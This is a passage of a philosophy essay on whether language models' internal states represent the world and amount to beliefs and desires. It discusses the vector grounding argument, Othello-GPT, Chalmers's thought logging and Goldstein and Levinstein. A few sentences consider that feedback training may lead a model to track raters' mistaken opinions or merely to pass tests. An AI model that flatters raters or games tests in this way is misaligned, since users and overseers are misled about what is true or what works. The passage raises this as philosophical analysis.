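In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a language model's internal states functions that involve the world. The developers of a chatbot usually train it first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the second stage and goes roughly like this:

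1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so.
2. A model's states can carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training texts were responding to the world.
3. Feedback favours answers that meet standards beyond the text, such as being true.
4. Some states survive or become stronger in training because the information they carry helps the model meet those standards.
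5. Those states therefore have the function of carrying that information, and they represent what it is about.

They add that the first stage may be enough in limited domains, and experiments like those on Othello support this. They don't think a camera or a body is necessary or sufficient.

Training seems to be enough to give a network's weights functions, whether or not we call it selection. Natural selection keeps some animals and eliminates others, whereas training usually adjusts a single network, changing each weight in the direction that would have reduced its errors. But the usual account of functions requires only that something be there because of what it did. A trained network's weights have their present values because of how they affected its earlier answers, much as a child's way of catching a ball results from earlier successes and failures.

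The third step is more doubtful. Raters reward what they believe to be true, or what they like. If most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will give that answer better ratings than the correct one. The function of the relevant state might then be to track raters' opinions. This is the problem of distance in a new form, because the opinion lies between the fact and the reward.

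The objection doesn't apply to every kind of feedback. If a model is rewarded for writing a program that runs correctly, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. A critic could still say that the function is only to pass the test. Whether the critic is right depends on whether a program that didn't work would ever pass.

The argument from the first stage is both stronger and more limited here. The state for a square in Othello-GPT exists because keeping track of that square helped the network predict legal moves. The program that generated the games also had to keep track of the position in some way to choose those moves, so the network's state tracks something that affected its training data. But nobody played these games and there were no physical discs, so the state represents a position in a game, if it represents anything.

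The same applies to the network that learned from random walks through Manhattan. Training preserved its states because they helped it predict turns by keeping track of a position in the pattern of streets. A made-up city with the same layout would have produced the same lists of turns and the same network. Our network is connected with New York because its lists came from the real street map, just as the name "Peano" in a training text came from people who used it for Peano. The case for saying that its states are about corners in New York therefore rests on the history of the data. If the network had instead learned by steering a taxi, with a reward for reaching the right address, the streets themselves would have helped determine which states training preserved.

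### From states to beliefs and desires

A network could represent the position on a board without believing anything. In ordinary psychology, a belief is an attitude to a proposition, for example, that it is raining. A desire can be an attitude to the same proposition, but it affects what we do very differently.

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that research on networks needs to identify both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes to them. We could find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system without knowing whether it was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the proposition, we would still need to know whether the system believed it, had it as a goal or was supposing it for the sake of argument, because an AI that believes a war has started is very different from one that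 wants a war.

Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. The main challenge he sets is thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI's most important attitudes over time. The system would need to record the judgements active at a given moment, which would be in the network's activations, and the beliefs the AI could draw on later, which would be in its weights.

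He treats the project as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl. Researchers are in a better position with a network than anyone was with Karl, because they really can inspect every part of it and rerun its whole history with one detail changed. But twisted interpretations are still possible, so a thought log needs some principle for ruling them out.

Chalmers wants to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, so he allows for "generalized" attitudes that may not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of raising it to 70. This makes the project easier to begin, but if a thermostat has goals in this sense, finding them in an AI doesn't show that it wants anything in the way that people do.

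Othello-GPT shows that we need much more than a probe to establish what a network's states represent. We can call its state for a square a belief that the disc there is black, since the state affects which moves the network treats as legal. But there is no obvious desire for this belief to combine with. Li and colleagues trained another version on games between human experts, and found that its predictions depended on many squares that were irrelevant to whether a move was legal. The goals that explain this version's moves are in the first place the players', since its training rewarded it for matching them. If experts regularly made a certain bad move, it would learn to predict that move, so its predictions don't show that it wants to win.

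Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models like ChatGPT have beliefs and desires. They think this requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. For the first, they take five conditions from theories of content:

- the system's states carry information about the world;
- the states affect what the system does;
- the system reasons with them in familiar ways;
- the relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent;
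- a process like selection produced them.

They find evidence for each and conclude that language models do have robust internal representations.

That evidence comes from different systems, though. The best results on the first two conditions concern Othello-GPT, which has never processed English, while the evidence they cite for the fourth comes from work on how language models represent colours and directions. If a theory requires one state to meet two conditions, it isn't enough for different states in different networks to meet one each. Meeting all five also wouldn't show that a state had one content rather than several, since many of the conditions could hold equally well whether the state is taken to represent a pattern of symbols or what those symbols stand for. Their conclusion is well supported for some states of some networks, but they state it more generally.

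Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about desires. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them. Someone who wants to save money will usually choose the cheaper of two similar flats, whichever one the agent mentions first. If a model's choice depended on the order, or reversed when we described the same flats in different words, it would be hard to explain its answers by a single desire. They think that models' behaviour in games suggests plans of the right kind, but that the evidence isn't decisive.

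Interventions could also help distinguish a desire from a habit. Suppose researchers found a state in a model that seemed to represent the goal of keeping a greenhouse warm. If it did represent that goal, strengthening it should make the model close the windows when the air outside was cold and open them when the air outside was hotter than the air inside. If the model closed the windows every time, the researchers would have found the cause of a habit. The first result would be much better evidence of a desire, because the model's action would depend on what it represented about the weather as well as on the goal.
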